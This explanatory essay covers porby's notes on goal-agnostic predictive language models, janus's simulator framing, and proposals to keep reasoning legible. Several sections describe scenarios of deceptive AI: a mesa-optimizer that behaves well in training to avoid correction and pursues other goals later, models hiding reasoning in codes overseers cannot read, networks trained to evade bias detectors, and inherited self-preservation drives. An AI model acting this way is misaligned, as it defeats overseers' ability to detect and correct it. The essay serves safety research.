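# porby's "Simulators, constraints, and goal agnosticism": can a model trained to predict be free of goals of its own?

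## What does the post claim, and how does it relate to janus's "Simulators"?

"Simulators, constraints, and goal agnosticism: porbynotes vol. 1" is a long set of notes on AI safety that the pseudonymous writer porby posted on 23 November 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed. Porby argues that a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, need not have goals of its own if it is trained only to predict text, even though it can produce the words and plans of characters who do have goals. Porby also proposes keeping the computation in each step of such a model small, so that its reasoning has to appear in text that people can read.

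Much of the older writing on AI risk assumes a machine with a goal. A capable system that pursues almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since both help it achieve the goal. If people can build very capable systems that have no goals, this argument doesn't apply to them.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a large neural network, which is to say a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. Its developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). In training, the network receives the beginning of some text and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the "loss":

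loss = −log p(next token | the tokens before it)

If the network gave the real token a probability of 50%, the loss is about 0.69. If it gave that token 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The program shifts all the adjustable values slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then goes on to the next example. Even a short sentence supplies several examples. In janus's sentence "The answer is a question", the network should predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on. The next example always uses the real text, whatever the network predicted.

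To generate text, a program gives the finished model a prompt and gets back a probability for each possible next token. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again for the next one. The user steers the output by choosing the prompt, which narrows down what is likely to follow; this is called conditioning. A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model, while commercial chatbots get further training.

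In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model acts, often for many steps, and gets a reward that depends on the outcome. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward.

### The simulator and what it plays out

Janus, another pseudonymous writer, published "Simulators" in September 2022, based on work at the AI safety company Conjecture. "Simulators" argued that people were discussing GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, using terms that predated any similar system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for instance, has a chapter on oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Janus considered whether each of the older categories fit GPT.

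- An agent acts to bring about some goal. GPT can write a villain and the hero who foils him in the same scene, and either of them can vanish when the scene changes.
- An oracle tries to give true answers. GPT continues a text, so a question may draw a falsehood, if that is what people tend to write at such a point, or simply more questions.
- A genie carries out commands. Scott Alexander, who explained janus's essay to a wider audience on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalled that before ChatGPT a plain order to write a poem about trees came out bungled.
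- A tool does a particular job, and nobody had trained GPT for a particular job.

GPT can imitate all four, given the right prompt. Janus mentions a user who got a correct answer by telling the model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself. This is baffling if GPT is an oracle, because it should already have been giving its best answer. If GPT only continues text, the prompt works because a text about a brilliant machine answering a question tends to contain a better answer.

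Janus argued against viewing GPT as an agent whose single goal is to predict text well. Such an agent, janus said, should steer towards text that is easy to predict, try to improve itself and resist shutdown. Training gives a GPT-style model no incentive to do any of this, because the model's training score doesn't depend on the consequences of its output. Alexander found the idea of GPT as such an agent as empty as calling physics an agent whose goal is for things to obey physical law.

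Janus found a better comparison for GPT in the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does, but if the student fails an exam, we don't attribute the failure to the laws. GPT corresponds to the laws because it is a fixed rule that assigns probabilities to the next token based on the text so far. Janus called this kind of model a simulator. Whatever the rule produces when applied repeatedly is a simulacrum (plural simulacra), whether that is a character, an argument between two characters or something with no mind at all. "Does GPT have goals?" is therefore two questions, one about the rule and one about the character it simulates.

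Under janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to the limit of the model's own power. Better prediction doesn't necessarily make the simulated characters more capable, because a good predictor must also simulate incompetent ones accurately.

Janus says this picture holds only if training produces a model that does nothing but predict, and "Simulators" leaves open whether it does.

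### Is "simulator" the right word?

By January 2023 the researcher Beth Barnes had objected, in *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, that the simulator frame adds little to the plainer description that the model predicts which token would come next in its training data. The two descriptions sometimes lead to different predictions. Suppose someone prompts a very capable model with text from a particular computer's terminal, hoping to read the files stored there. A literal simulator of the world would reproduce those files. On Barnes's description, the model would produce whatever would have followed the text if it had appeared in the training data, which could easily be something a person made up.

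Models that already existed illustrate the same point when they invent content. Barnes gave a model a prompt that announced a blog post but included only its title, then asked what the post said about the history of the field. The model described the missing post's contents. This is a reasonable prediction, because training data include many pages whose text was lost in processing. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023) tried prompts in which characters known for their honesty review films that do not exist. A faithful simulation of an honest person would admit to never having heard of the film, but the model wrote reviews. Ryan Greenblatt's *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (2023) added that a prompt rarely identifies one author, so the model's probabilities cover many possible authors at once. A system can be very good at that kind of prediction and still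 be bad at generating a plausible text.

Other critics objected to janus's essay as a whole. A comment on the post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* collects several of these criticisms. Oliver Habryka called the core thesis wrong, mainly because a simulation, in the ordinary sense, steps a system forward in time. He argued that GPT is unlikely to arrive at a token that way, and that much of what goes on inside it must be plain problem-solving. Alex Turner granted that janus had spotted something large that earlier speculation had missed, but thought talk of "simulating" often gives a false sense of understanding.

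Zack M. Davis conceded most of this in reply. He agreed that language models are predictors and that janus should perhaps have picked another word. But he argued that they didn't fit the categories of 2014, which he considered the most surprising development in AI in years. A commenter under Barnes's post defended the frame on similar grounds, saying its main value was to correct the habit of treating base models as traditional rational agents. The commenter also thought the frame adds to "next-token prediction" the idea that the tokens come from many different authors, so different prompts should bring out different behaviour.

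Barnes's wording seems to be the better guide to what a model will output. The simulator frame is more useful for distinguishing the model from the character, and that distinction doesn't require the network to run a simulated world internally. Defenders of janus take the "simulation" in the essay to be the growing text, with each added token as one time step. Porby takes only the distinction between model and character from the frame. Porby uses "simulator" and "predictor" almost interchangeably, and the argument in the notes rests on prediction.

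### What porby claims and adds

Porby calls a model without goals "goal agnostic". Such a model has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning none that persist whatever the prompt. People can misread the term, and porby explained in a later *FAQ* (2023) that it does not mean an optimizer that can be given any goal. By then porby was not happy with the term.

In the notes, porby limits the thesis to the model itself, since an agent that the model simulates can still have goals. Porby compares a model that behaves like a murderer with one that behaves like the laws of physics, under which a murderer acts over many steps. Someone can die in either case. A predictor will also produce deception if asked for it, and a model with no goals of its own does not care about people.

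Porby still thinks the second case is much better. Each run of the network adds one token, and between runs a user who understands what is going on can stop the process or change the text. A model without goals also has no motive to hide its workings from researchers who examine it. Porby writes in the *FAQ* that you can make such a system do bad things, whereas a strong optimizer with almost any goal tends toward them by default. This is less reassuring if people can easily produce a dangerous character by accident, and porby doesn't expect the average user to be very careful.

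It also depends on the model and the character staying separate, and Barnes was unsure they would. Barnes suggested that it might be fairly easy to turn an agent the model simulates into the model itself, and that training might do this unintentionally, but called the idea speculative.

Janus ended "Simulators" with a list of open problems, and porby's notes tentatively answer some of them. Janus asked how anyone would test whether a simulator is faithful to prediction. Porby proposes looking for prediction bias, a systematic gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, arguing that a model has to distort its predictions to push towards a goal. Janus also asked what happens when developers modify a predictor with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model based on people's ratings of its output. Porby sorts training methods by whether they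 should keep the model goal agnostic. Training it to fill in a gap in the middle of a text looks as harmless as training it to predict the next token, but applying reward training directly to the model looks risky.

The design proposal also draws on janus's essay. Janus complained that researchers kept asking GPT for finished answers when its strength lay in long, multi-step processes. Porby turns this into a safety measure by proposing to make each step too weak to solve a hard problem alone, so that the model has to do the work in the text it generates. The model would then supply something like "laws of thought" for the characters it simulates, a set of small, legible moves.

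### A braindump and its readers

Porby presents the text as a place to "braindump safety notes while waiting on training runs to complete", promises neither novelty nor correctness, and admits to handwaving where proofs would be nice. That description is fair, since the notes suggest several experiments but report no results from them. The suggestions include training an agent to pursue a goal while fooling a detector, and measuring how strongly reinforcement learning must push a predictor before it behaves like an agent. Porby also raises the question of how the proposed architecture would work, but answers only "Dodge!". Some of the ideas still had obvious flaws, and porby worried about publishing something that would mainly help people build more powerful AI. Thinking it through moved porby's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe "ever so slightly down", because the industry had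 stumbled into systems with a more promising property than porby would have expected ten years earlier.

Few people responded to the notes. GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists them with 37 points and two comments, in a week when several other posts passed 100 points. The comments are an exchange between janus and porby. Janus wrote that they had "independently converged on many of the same ideas" and was glad of it, because they found writing very hard and wanted nothing more than for someone else to get there first. Janus also made some technical remarks, including a warning about characters that notice they are inside a simulation. Porby replied that "Simulators" had crystallized a lot of half-formed thoughts. On LessWrong, the notes belong to a sequence (an ordered collection of posts) also titled *Simulators*.

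Janus's essay was discussed much more widely. Besides Alexander's account, there was a seminar series on it, and participants published some of their discussions as the *Simulator seminar sequence*. The simulator frame was still in use in July 2025, when *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (Petillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) concluded a sequence of posts on what it means to think of language models as tools, agents or simulators.

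Porby later restated the argument in shorter, more careful pieces. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* (2023) discusses why it seems misleading to call a predictor an agent, even though some peculiar utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) always fits its behaviour. *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* (2023) discusses how tightly training constrains a model when every output gets its own correction. The *FAQ* came after both. In 2023, a reader of one of porby's later posts reported understanding perhaps 30% of it. Porby suggested some background reading and mentioned the 2022 notes last, describing them as very long and containing some thoughts "I don't entirely endorse anymore".

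## Why would a model trained to predict have no goals of its own?

In 2022, porby proposed looking for a model's goals by checking its predictions for bias. Suppose a language model had the goal of winning at chess, and someone asked it to continue the record of a game between mediocre players. An accurate predictor would give mediocre moves a high probability, but this model would overestimate how often such players make strong moves. The loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so this bias raises the average loss. Training should therefore remove the bias, and with it any goal that caused it.

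### What a bias costs

A scoring rule grades forecasts against what happens. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The loss for language models is a strictly proper rule with its sign flipped, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023).

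Say that after a certain text the next token is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If the model reports a probability q for "yes", then

average loss = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The expected loss is lowest at q = 70%, where it is 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At 90% it rises to 0.765, so a model that pushed "yes" that hard would have a higher expected loss on every such text. At 71%, the loss is only 0.00024 above the minimum. For small biases, the extra loss grows roughly with the square of the bias, so training discourages a tiny push only very weakly.

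This matters for porby's proposal to run a model many times and compare its probabilities with the truth. A systematic gap could be an error, but porby thinks it is where to start looking for an agent. Distinguishing a probability of 71% from 70% by counting outcomes takes more than 8,000 trials, and long prompts almost never recur word for word, so testers would have to pool results from many different texts. Porby asks how much bias a goal needs compared with how much people can detect, and suggests an experiment in which one network learns to distinguish a plain predictor from a deliberately biased one by looking at inputs and outputs, while another learns to achieve goals while avoiding detection by the first. If the second network succeeds, bias tests are a poor safeguard, and developers would need models whose design rules out hidden goals.

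A test also covers only the inputs that someone tries. Porby's partial fix is another model that learns which kinds of input the testers have covered, so that the predictor runs only on those. Porby expects this to be almost useless against a strong adversary.

Although the loss penalises bias, training may not remove all of it. A proper scoring rule determines where the loss is lowest, but doesn't guarantee that training reaches that point. Porby expects the remaining errors to come from too little training or too small a network, and sees no reason why such errors should add up to a goal. That seems right for scattered errors, but is less obvious for errors that happen to reinforce each other.

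### Does a predictor want to predict well?

As janus argued, training gives a model no reason to steer towards text that is easy to predict. Suppose the training text is "The answer is a question", and after "The" the model shifts some probability from "answer" to a word that would lead to a more predictable sentence. Its loss on that token goes up, and the later tokens get no easier to predict, because the training program supplies the real text, "The answer", before the model predicts the next token. In the *FAQ*, porby contrasts this with a reward for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode. If the model's early outputs can make later predictions easier, that reward permits a model that really does "want" to predict well.

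So the outputs are short-sighted, in the sense that training doesn't reward the model for sacrificing one prediction to improve another. But the computation behind them can look ahead. In GPT-style networks, the computation for later tokens can use intermediate results from earlier ones, so it helps to prepare some of those results in advance. Even predicting a single token can require looking ahead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a LessWrong thread about research at the AI company Anthropic, includes an example from one of the researchers. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, a model that answers "An astronomer" has to predict that a word starting with a vowel is coming before it can choose "An" over "A".

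Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found planning over a longer stretch when Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". The concept "rabbit" was active inside the network before the model began the second line, though the researchers had expected it to pick a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed the concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". In a trial on 25 poems, the model ended its line on the injected word 70% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after learning to predict text, so this case alone can't show that prediction produces planning. Anthropic also warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

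Later work suggests the ability is widespread but limited. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of such planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable values). In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that the ability grows with model size in the Qwen-3 family, although even the large models they tested seldom planned far ahead. Such results need careful interpretation because a network can carry information about a rhyme without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore counts a position in the network as a causally active planning site only if swapping in the internal state from a different poem redirects the output to that poem's rhyme.

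None of this contradicts porby's argument, since a model that predicts poems well has to anticipate rhymes. But it shows that a predictor can hold a target internally and choose intermediate words to reach it, and a hidden goal would need the same ability. Porby had already written in 2023 that the boundary of a forward pass (one run of the network, which yields one token) isn't special, since steps inside a pass must also serve later steps. Porby guessed that models of the time were far from doing a worrying amount of this.

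### The definition of 2023

The *FAQ* gives goal agnosticism a definition with two parts:

- A random sample of the system's behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimizer with preferences about the outside world that people can't correct.
- Nobody can describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. Its best description is an agent that cares only about which output it gives for which input.

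Porby uses a machine made of two bots and a switch to show why the definition needs both parts. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to bring about the worst possible outcome. The combined machine has no unconditional preferences, because everything depends on the switch, yet flipping the switch at random causes a disaster half the time. Porby compares a language model's prompt to a switch with an illustrative 10^500 positions, only one of which activates DevilBot. By "negligible", porby means a probability far below 0.1%, something like the chance of guessing a text from its cryptographic fingerprint. People don't choose prompts at random, so the definition offers little protection against someone who is looking for DevilBot.

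Porby illustrates why training would produce a system like this with a model that learns to predict two players, one of regular chess and one of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. Suppose the antichess player's preferences affect the model's predictions for a regular game. The model predicts that the player will give away the queen, but the player moves it to safety. The prediction has a high loss, so training weakens the preference in that context. In an antichess game, the same preference leads to a good prediction, so training strengthens it there, and the preference survives only on the condition that the game is antichess.

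As the training data becomes more varied, fewer preferences can hold across all of it. Two players may share some preferences, but practically none hold across data from a go player, weak players of every game, novelists, computer programs and logs of physical experiments. This breadth is essential. According to porby, a model that learns to predict one particular human under all conditions would not be goal agnostic, because that human has preferences about the world.

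The argument seems weakest for preferences that nearly all the data's authors share. In a footnote, porby considers a predictor of all humans and is fairly relaxed about it keeping moderate goals that every human endorses. But almost everyone also wants to stay alive, and that preference would be less welcome in a machine. Porby could answer that programs and data logs don't contain this wish, so a predictor still has to make it conditional on a person being the author. The wish would then belong to the characters and not to the model, provided the model distinguishes the contexts well.

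### Instrumentality and coherence

Some utility function always fits a predictor's behaviour, so in 2023 porby proposed looking instead at "instrumentality", the extent to which a model takes steps it does not value in themselves to reach a goal. An agent that is rewarded only after thousands of moves in a game must learn a policy made almost entirely of such steps. A predictor that is graded immediately on every output does not need to take any such steps outside itself.

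Whether a predictor develops goals of its own depends less on its final output than on how much freedom training leaves it in producing that output. Porby imagines a model that must cross a landscape, collect clues, trick gatekeepers and fight monsters before it may output a prediction. The prediction could get the same grade as an ordinary predictor's, but training also rewards this model for getting past obstacles, so it is much harder to say what it would do elsewhere. Next-token training leaves less freedom. *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* argues that the trillions of corrections in next-token training rule out far more unwanted goals than an occasional reward at the end of a task.

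Porby's *One path to coherence* (2023) argues that an ideal predictor is already coherent in the formal sense, meaning that its behaviour maximises some utility function. This is a response to the common worry that a sufficiently capable system will remove its inconsistencies and end up pursuing one goal. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can lose money by paying for each swap until it is back where it started, which gives it a reason to change. The ideal predictor's utility function covers only its own outputs, given its inputs. The model may predict that one character gets rich and another goes bankrupt without having conflicting desires about money, because it has no desires about money. It also doesn't have to change anything in the world to get what it "values", because giving the output is enough.

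Porby adds that a predictor slightly off this ideal would most easily become coherent by making its remaining preferences conditional too, because moving towards a single goal in the world would clash with the many conditional preferences it already has. The *FAQ* concedes that coherence theorems don't force a system to take this easiest path. Outside selection could also push the other way, because a model with no preference for continuing to exist will tend to lose out to systems that have one if they compete for resources.

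### Predictions that make themselves true

The argument so far assumes that the true probability of an event doesn't depend on the model's forecast, but a forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose an event is 90% likely if the model announces a probability above 50%, and 10% likely otherwise. A bank run could work this way, since depositors who read that one is coming may withdraw their money. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are then both accurate, and both have an average loss of 0.325. Because the losses are equal, a model could choose between the forecasts according to a goal and show no bias.

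The classical theory of scoring rules assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper in which McCarthy states this assumption explicitly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that without it, a proper rule can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world.

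Oesterheld and colleagues studied an expert who picks whichever forecast will score best, taking its influence into account. They proved that under mild conditions this forecast is almost never accurate. For example, suppose that announcing a probability p makes the event's actual probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The only accurate forecast is 60%, which has an average log loss of 0.673. Announcing 82% makes the event 71% likely and lowers the average loss to 0.638. This forecast is off by 11 points, but it scores better because it makes the event more predictable.

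Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that bring the forecaster's best-scoring report as close to accurate as one likes, provided the forecaster's influence on the outcome is limited. They also proved that no rule does this in general for three or more outcomes, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

These results would count against porby's argument if language models learned in this way, but in pretraining the text already exists and the model's outputs cannot change it. Oesterheld and colleagues also considered training that holds the outcomes fixed while it improves the forecast, then gathers new outcomes and repeats. Under suitable conditions, this leads to accurate forecasts. Where several forecasts are accurate, the starting point helps decide which one the model reaches. In the 90/10 case, the procedure does not favour either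 accurate forecast. A model that starts at 60% is trained on outcomes in which the event happens 90% of the time, so it moves up, while one that starts at 40% moves down.

In the *FAQ*, porby replies that prompts rarely leave a self-referring prediction completely open, because they contain clues that narrow it down, and these clues differ between prompts. In eight runs of a self-referring prompt, GPT-4 answered "mirror" three times, "consistency" twice and three other words once each. After a very subtle change to the prompt, it guessed correctly every time. To steer the world through such predictions, a model would have to bias them in the same direction across many prompts, and porby sees nothing in training that would create such a bias. This makes steering unlikely but not impossible. *One path to coherence* acknowledges that the pull towards the ideal is weaker for self-referring predictions,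 and recommends constraining them by some other means.

### An optimizer inside the predictor

Training might also produce a goal-seeking process inside the network, called a mesa-optimizer. If this process could detect that it was in training, it could predict perfectly there and pursue something else on unfamiliar inputs. Its training loss would be as low as that of a network that only predicts, so the two can't be distinguished by their loss. Anyone arguing that a trained predictor has no goals of its own therefore has to explain why training would not produce such a network.

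Porby expects capable predictors to contain some kind of internal optimization, so the disagreement is about what that optimization would aim at. The most likely failure that porby can think of starts with a general-purpose optimizer that is easy to redirect to new targets. Because it is useful for prediction, more and more of the network's predictions come to rely on it. It then becomes capable enough to recognise when it is being trained. Finally, its target changes from "predict this" to "pursue something else, and predict this during training to avoid being changed".

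Porby doubts several of these steps. Training may not favour an optimizer that is so easy to redirect. The flip would have to happen before training could correct it. The network would also have to predict as well as before while doing a more complicated job. A network that can't yet recognise training can't hide a wrong goal, so training corrects whatever harm the goal does to its predictions.

On unfamiliar inputs, where training has not corrected the model's behavior, porby expects mostly noise, with scattered regions in which the model acts like one agent or another. Porby sees no reason for these agents to share a goal.

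This reply depends on how training behaves and on how much room the network has. To show that the type of loss is not enough to rule out hidden goals, porby describes a predictor that contains a whole simulated world, in which a hero spends years on a quest to bring back each prediction. Such a model has the usual inputs, outputs and loss, but it leaves plenty of room for a hidden goal to develop. Porby thinks present designs are much more constrained, but admits that small experiments can't prove future models goal agnostic. Porby writes that evidence against goal agnosticism would be a "huge update".

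### Bengio's Scientist AI

Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio proposed a similar system in 2025 called "Scientist AI". Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea and calls the predictor "disinterested" because it has no stake in the effects of its answers. Training must not reward, rank or select a predictor for the consequences of using its answers, so developers may not even choose between saved versions of the model based on how well each one did after release.

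Porby would presumably agree with that rule, but Bengio and colleagues are less comfortable with ordinary text prediction. They think a model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Their design therefore begins by changing the data so that most texts become records of who said what, rather than starting from an existing language model. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe. The system treats the statement as evidence that the company said so, and the predictor has to judge separately whether the product is safe.

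In this design, when a forecast would influence events, the predictor estimates what would happen if the system announced a given answer. If several answers would each come true once announced, ordinary program code chooses between them using explicit criteria that people can audit. This takes the choice away from the model, whereas porby hopes that the prompt will usually determine which answer the model gives.

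The paper also replaces the informal case against inner optimizers with a bound:

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with the same loss, counting all the predictors that random initialisation could produce. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small, because training contains no signal that favours danger. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

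The inequality is a theorem under the paper's assumptions, but nobody has measured either number. Someone who expects training to find deceptive optimizers will say that C is enormous, which is the same disagreement they would have with porby. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an inner optimizer could in principle give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They have specified what the data conversion must achieve, but not yet an algorithm that achieves it.

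## How would limiting each step of computation keep the model's reasoning readable?

A goal hidden inside a predictor requires computation that nobody can read. The "constraints" in the title of porby's notes are limits on how much of this computation the network can do. Porby wants each run of the network to do so little that any hard problem takes many runs, with readable text passing between them.

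### What fits in one forward pass

GPT and nearly all other large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each forward pass goes through the stack once. If an algorithm needs more steps in a row than the layers can carry out, a single pass can't run it, however the model is trained. Later passes can reuse results from earlier ones, but each layer can take them only from the layers below it, so reuse doesn't allow a longer chain of steps. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a written token.

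Only steps that have to wait for an earlier result count towards the limit. Someone adding eight numbers one at a time makes seven additions in a row. A network can add four pairs at once, then add the four results in two pairs, then add the last two, which takes three rounds. Doubling the list adds only one round, so 1,000 numbers need ten.

Porby's harder case is multiplying two long whole numbers in a single pass. If the network does this by repeated addition, it needs more steps for larger numbers. Faster methods exist. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, cite a proof that circuits of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length if the circuits grow with the numbers, so a fixed number of layers can be enough in principle. But training may not find such a solution. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*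 (2025) attributes models' failure to learn multiplication to the standard training method, which doesn't push a network to learn how distant digits affect each other. A model that learned to carry out written steps internally did find those connections.

Porby suggests estimating the limit by training larger and larger networks on a task until one learns it, then shrinking that network as far as possible. The estimate is rough, because a smaller network might learn the same task from better data. Porby would use the method only for harmless tasks, since testing for a dangerous ability this way means building a network that has it. Limiting depth alone isn't enough, because a very wide network can replace many steps with a huge lookup table.

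### What written steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute, depending on how many tokens it writes before answering. Their results assume standard conjectures in complexity theory and, for the last two cases, a slightly modified transformer.

- With no written steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC0, which circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. It can't always tell whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two given points.
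- If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length (on the order of ten steps for 1,000 tokens), it gains little, and the street problem stays out of reach.
- If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input, it can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in.
- If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, the usual definition of a feasible computation.

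The extra power comes from writing down intermediate results, as a construction by Li and colleagues shows. A transformer that writes T tokens can evaluate any circuit of T logic gates. Each token records the output of one gate. To compute the next output, the network looks up two earlier values and combines them, which takes only a few layers however deep the circuit is.

They also trained small transformers to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, which is like following five cups through a shuffle. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing. Transformers that wrote out the intermediate arrangements could solve the task. Using those arrangements only as extra training targets, without letting the model reread them, worked much less well, so the extra information in training doesn't fully explain the benefit.

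These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they can't show whether a particular model could plan a particular deception in one pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes connecting such results to real trained models as a central challenge.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count the simple operations in the longest chain that a model can run without a readable step. Their upper bounds are 4,490 for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high, because most of the extra parameters work in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that written reasoning may be easier to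 interpret when less serial computation happens between tokens, and porby's design depends on this.

### The small-step design

Porby objects that GPT, as usually used, gets one attempt at each token. If the computation needed for an answer doesn't fit in that attempt, the model outputs something that merely looks like an answer. Developers dealt with this by building larger models, which made each step harder to interpret.

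Porby would make each step of computation smaller. Given 3x + 5 = 20, a language model of 2022 might jump straight to a value for x. Under porby's proposal, one stage would subtract 5 from both sides and a later one would divide by 3, each with its reason written out. The model would pass intermediate results from one run to the next in human language, so it would do everything by, in porby's words, "explaining itself to itself."

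The network would also store as few facts as possible. When the model needed a fact, it would look it up in an approved source as an explicit reasoning step, leaving a record people could audit. This would save space in the network and make it harder for the model to replace reasoning with memory. Testers can check for this by putting a false fact in the prompt. If the reasoning relies on the true fact instead, the model is drawing on memory. Porby also expects simple rules to behave more predictably than complicated ones on unfamiliar inputs.

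A model must be a certain minimum size to reason in language. Porby doubts that a model with 10 million parameters could contribute useful reasoning in English, and guesses that each step would still need billions. A model limited to arithmetic or another narrow subject could be smaller and use a smaller vocabulary.

### Why trust what the model writes?

Porby's argument has two premises: the model can't finish the task without writing down real intermediate work, and it has no motive to disguise that work because it has no goals.

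If the model can find the answer within one pass, the text before the answer can be anything that plausibly belongs there, even if the model has no goals. A predictor tends to write the explanation that people would write, whatever the network computed. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found the planned rhymes, also looked at how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

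If a model needs to write out its reasoning but has a goal to hide, it can write text that looks harmless to people while carrying the necessary reasoning to its own later runs in a code that nobody knows to look for. Limiting the computation in each step makes such a code harder to produce, but doesn't by itself ensure that the words mean what they seem to mean.

The text can also become unreadable when the model has no motive to make it so. Porby imagines a second network that supplies hints to a language model and gets a reward whenever they help. The hints would probably turn into strings that exploit quirks of the language model, since nothing rewards the network for writing hints that people understand. Such strings are neuralese, a code that works between computations but that people can't read. Using the same network for hints and ordinary text would probably keep the hints in English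 at first, but porby expects them to drift as training continues. The same problem affects attempts to make a network keep its memory in plain language, and porby's unpublished designs still tended to collapse into neuralese.

Porby would allow some neuralese on tiny subproblems, with readable checkpoints above them. Porby argues that the neuralese should be possible to decode because a model without goals is not trying to hide anything. That seems plausible for a small calculation, but a code can be very hard to read even if no one designed it to be.

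### How large should a step be?

A step can also be too small to be informative. It would be very hard to predict a murder from a complete chemical description of the murderer. At the other extreme, a step that covers hours or days of a simulated character's thinking gives the character time to plan where nobody can see. Porby wants the step size that gives people the best chance of noticing when reasoning goes wrong, but has no principle for finding it.

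Janus, commenting on the notes, treated this as interface design. The interface should expose a limited set of variables that predict the important parts of the model's future behaviour about as well as possible. Statisticians call a set of variables a Markov blanket if, once you know them, no other variable improves the prediction. People should also be able to read the variables and, ideally, change them. Janus thought that prompts in ordinary language do this fairly well, but that many of the variables that matter for control are only loosely tied to the words. This makes porby's question more precise but gives no method for finding the variables. Porby suggested an experiment to compare how well people catch and control models through different interfaces.

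Some expertise may not break into readable steps. Strong go players can struggle to explain a move to a weaker player because they chose it by intuition from thousands of games. Porby proposes testing whether a go program that plays like AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion-beating system, can correctly explain its moves to a grandmaster. If it can't, porby would use such systems only on problems where people can check the result without understanding the insight behind it. These include formal proofs, since a computer can verify each step, but not the design of a mysterious new device, which nobody can verify that way before building it.

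Porby held back the concrete designs, partly fearing they would mainly make AI more powerful. The new part of one abandoned idea would have improved little besides capability. More generally, a small network that competes with large ones is already a more efficient AI system, and other developers could remove the parts that keep it readable if those parts slowed it down.

### What reasoning models changed

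AI companies have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. As in the proposal, these models do hard work over many written steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that depth per pass had grown slowly in models with public weights, and that none of those that reason in text exceeded 17,000 on their version of the measure.

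But developers added more steps without making each one small, and the models still store a vast amount of knowledge. Most models also learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which porby had ruled out unless it worked through a predictor. With this training, the reasoning text has to help produce correct answers as well as resemble human writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think imitation of human text still shapes the reasoning more than the reward does, but that much heavier reward training could change this. The depth measure of Sheffield and colleagues would not detect the change, because it counts text as readable if the model first learned it from human material, even if later training garbles it.

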